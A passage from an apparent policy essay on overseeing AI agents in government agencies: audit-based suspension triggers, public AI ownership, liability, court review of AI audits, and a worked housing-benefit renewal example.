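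Triggers for suspending an agent make stopping a popular system depend less on an official's courage, but they are hard to set. Suppose an agency audits 150 of an agent's decisions each month and suspends the agent if more than 3% are wrong. If the true error rate is a steady 2%, chance alone will trigger a suspension in about 18% of months, and the chance of at least one suspension in a year is about 91%. Auditing 600 decisions a month would reduce the monthly chance to under 4%, but at half an hour each, the audits would take 3,600 hours a year instead of 900.

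Xavier says he hasn't tested the framework. The framework also needs staff who understand new models well enough to notice when one creates a new risk. Few small agencies have such staff, but a national office could monitor new models for many agencies at once.

### Publicly owned AI and agency liability

Public ownership would address dependence on suppliers. The security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders, among others, have argued for "public AI", meaning models that public bodies build and run for public purposes. In September 2025, two Swiss federal universities and the national supercomputing centre released the language model Apertus with its weights and training data. An agency would have the same control over such a model as over any open-weight model, and could also inspect the training data and help decide what the next version should do. Schmitz and Bryson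 warn that a supplier could use a government's dependence for blackmail or lose interest in the product, which is a reason for public AI, although they don't propose it themselves.

The main difficulty with public models is money and talent. Private companies spend far more on their models than most governments could, and officials may prefer a better commercial model to a public one. But a public model doesn't have to be the best available to sort letters or check forms, and governments could share the cost. Public ownership would do less about the capability gap, because an official with access to the training data still can't tell what the model learned from it.

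A state-owned AI laboratory would give the government of the day more power. Schmitz and Bryson worry that a future government with bad intentions could quickly turn AI in the bureaucracy against the constitution, and suggest that agencies test how easily this could happen. A private supplier can refuse a use it considers dangerous, as Anthropic did with the US Defense Department, but a state-owned laboratory might find it harder to refuse.

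Liability rules would make agencies pay for the harm they cause without changing ownership. Sill (2026), in *Government agencies must be held responsible for negative outcomes*, argues for enforceable accountability that covers both an agency's own systems and its suppliers'. In his example, software wrongly marks a benefit application as suspicious, so help arrives late. The delay harms the applicant, who may have no refusal to appeal.

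A right to compensation doesn't require officials to understand the system, because a claimant only has to show that the result was wrong. But few people may claim. If an agent's errors cost 2,000 people $500 each, the harm is $1 million. If 5% of them claim, the agency pays $50,000, so it has no financial reason to spend $300,000 preventing the errors. Requiring the agency to compensate everyone affected whenever it found a fault would give it that reason, but would also give it less reason to look for faults. An outside auditor who chose which cases to review could reduce that problem.

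Taxpayers would also fund the compensation, and the managers who chose the system might lose nothing. After the MiDAS errors, Michigan's Supreme Court allowed claims against the state, but a federal appeals court ruled that the agency's leaders did not have to stand trial.

### Courts that check the audit

*Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) argues that US administrative law faces a "capability-accountability trap". Agencies need experts to handle complicated problems, but courts, Congress and the public find the experts' work hard to understand. The law has responded by requiring records, reasons and public comment, but these procedures have themselves become hard to follow. A recent change to one number in an air pollution standard took three years, 700,000 public comments and a 200-page explanation.

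His alternative is a "scrutable" state, in which outsiders can understand why an agency acted and identify who was responsible. He thinks AI could help by letting judges and citizens question a huge record cheaply. Each agency would keep a dossier on every AI system it used in a decision, covering its purpose, testing, monitoring and versions. The law would define which model updates count as changing the rule the agency applies, and those updates would require a new public process. Courts would base their deference on whether an agency had audited its AI against set standards of quality, fairness and accuracy, rather than on the agency's expertise.

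Judges would only need to recognise a good audit, which is easier than understanding the model, but an audit can also mislead. Most judges would have thought the widely used airline benchmark was rigorous, although nearly half its tasks contained errors. An audit also measures performance across many cases, and 99% accuracy on other people's cases doesn't help a claimant who was wrongly refused.

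The dossier would partly address the first of these problems by giving a claimant's lawyer something specific to challenge. Caputo adds that courts could reuse one evaluation across many decisions, so the cost of oversight need not grow as fast as the government's work. The plan for outsiders to use AI is less certain to work, because a judge's model that makes the same mistakes as the agency's model may confirm them.

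### One agent for benefit renewals

These proposals conflict when an agency tries to apply them together. Suppose an agency reviews housing benefit for 100,000 people a year. It wants an AI agent to read each file, compare the person's income with employers' records, ask for missing documents and renew the benefit. In a typical year, 80,000 people keep the same amount or get more, 15,000 get less and 5,000 lose the benefit.

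Under Green's proposal, the agency would first test its staff and the agent together on past renewals with known answers, then seek approval from an elected body. The supervision guides and the limits on delegation suggest dividing the work roughly as follows.

| Step | Who acts | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Read the file and income records | Agent, which can't change them | Reading changes nothing, though data could still leak |
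| Ask for missing documents | Agent for the first request, then an official | People may give up after repeated requests |
| Renew at the same or a higher amount | Agent, once audits support it | The person keeps receiving money |
| Reduce or end the benefit | Official, after the agent prepares the file | Back pay can't undo an eviction |
| Excuse a late form | Official, with no recommendation from the agent | No test can settle the right answer |

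The first conflict is between speed and approval. Suppose officials have 10,000 hours a year to review the agency's 100,000 renewals. If they must approve every renewal, they have six minutes for each. If they approve only the 20,000 that reduce or end a benefit, and spend 900 hours auditing some of the others, they have about 27 minutes for each approval. Requiring fewer approvals therefore gives officials more time for the cases where an error would do the most harm.

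The drawback is that nobody checks most of the automatic renewals. At a 2% error rate, 1,600 of them would be wrong. Some people would be overpaid and might later face a debt that wasn't their fault. Others would be due an increase and never learn of it, so the auditors would have to look for missed increases as well as overpayments.

Narrow permissions protect some of claimants' data but can make the process worse for them. If the agency doesn't let the agent see employers' records, the agent has to ask every claimant for payslips. If 10% don't answer and the agency treats silence as ineligibility, 10,000 people will lose their benefit, twice as many as should, and some may be unable to pay their rent.

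Stopping the agent safely is also difficult. IMDA advises organisations to block an agent's action when nobody is available to approve it. That is sensible for a payment to a new account, but a benefit may expire if nobody renews it. With 400 renewals due each working day, a two-week shutdown would affect 4,000 people, of whom about 3,800 would still be entitled to some benefit. Officials couldn't process the renewals by hand, because at half an hour each the work would need 25 full-time officials, and 10,000 hours a year covers only about five.

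The agency would therefore need legal authority to keep paying people while the agent is off. If the benefit is $600 a month, paying it for two extra weeks to the 200 people who should have lost it would cost about $60,000, plus some overpayment to people whose benefit should have been reduced. Letting all 4,000 benefits lapse for the same two weeks would withhold more than $1 million, most of it owed to the recipients.

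Requiring public approval for updates can conflict with keeping the system current. If the supplier releases a new model every three months and each approval takes four, the agency will always be behind. Caputo's test for important changes would help, but someone has to define "important". The agency could run the old and new versions on 2,000 past renewals and compare the results. If 10 outcomes changed, about 500 people a year would get a different answer at that rate. A new vote might not be needed if all 10 changes were small increases, but it probably should be required if 10 people lost benefits, even if the new model is more accurate overall.
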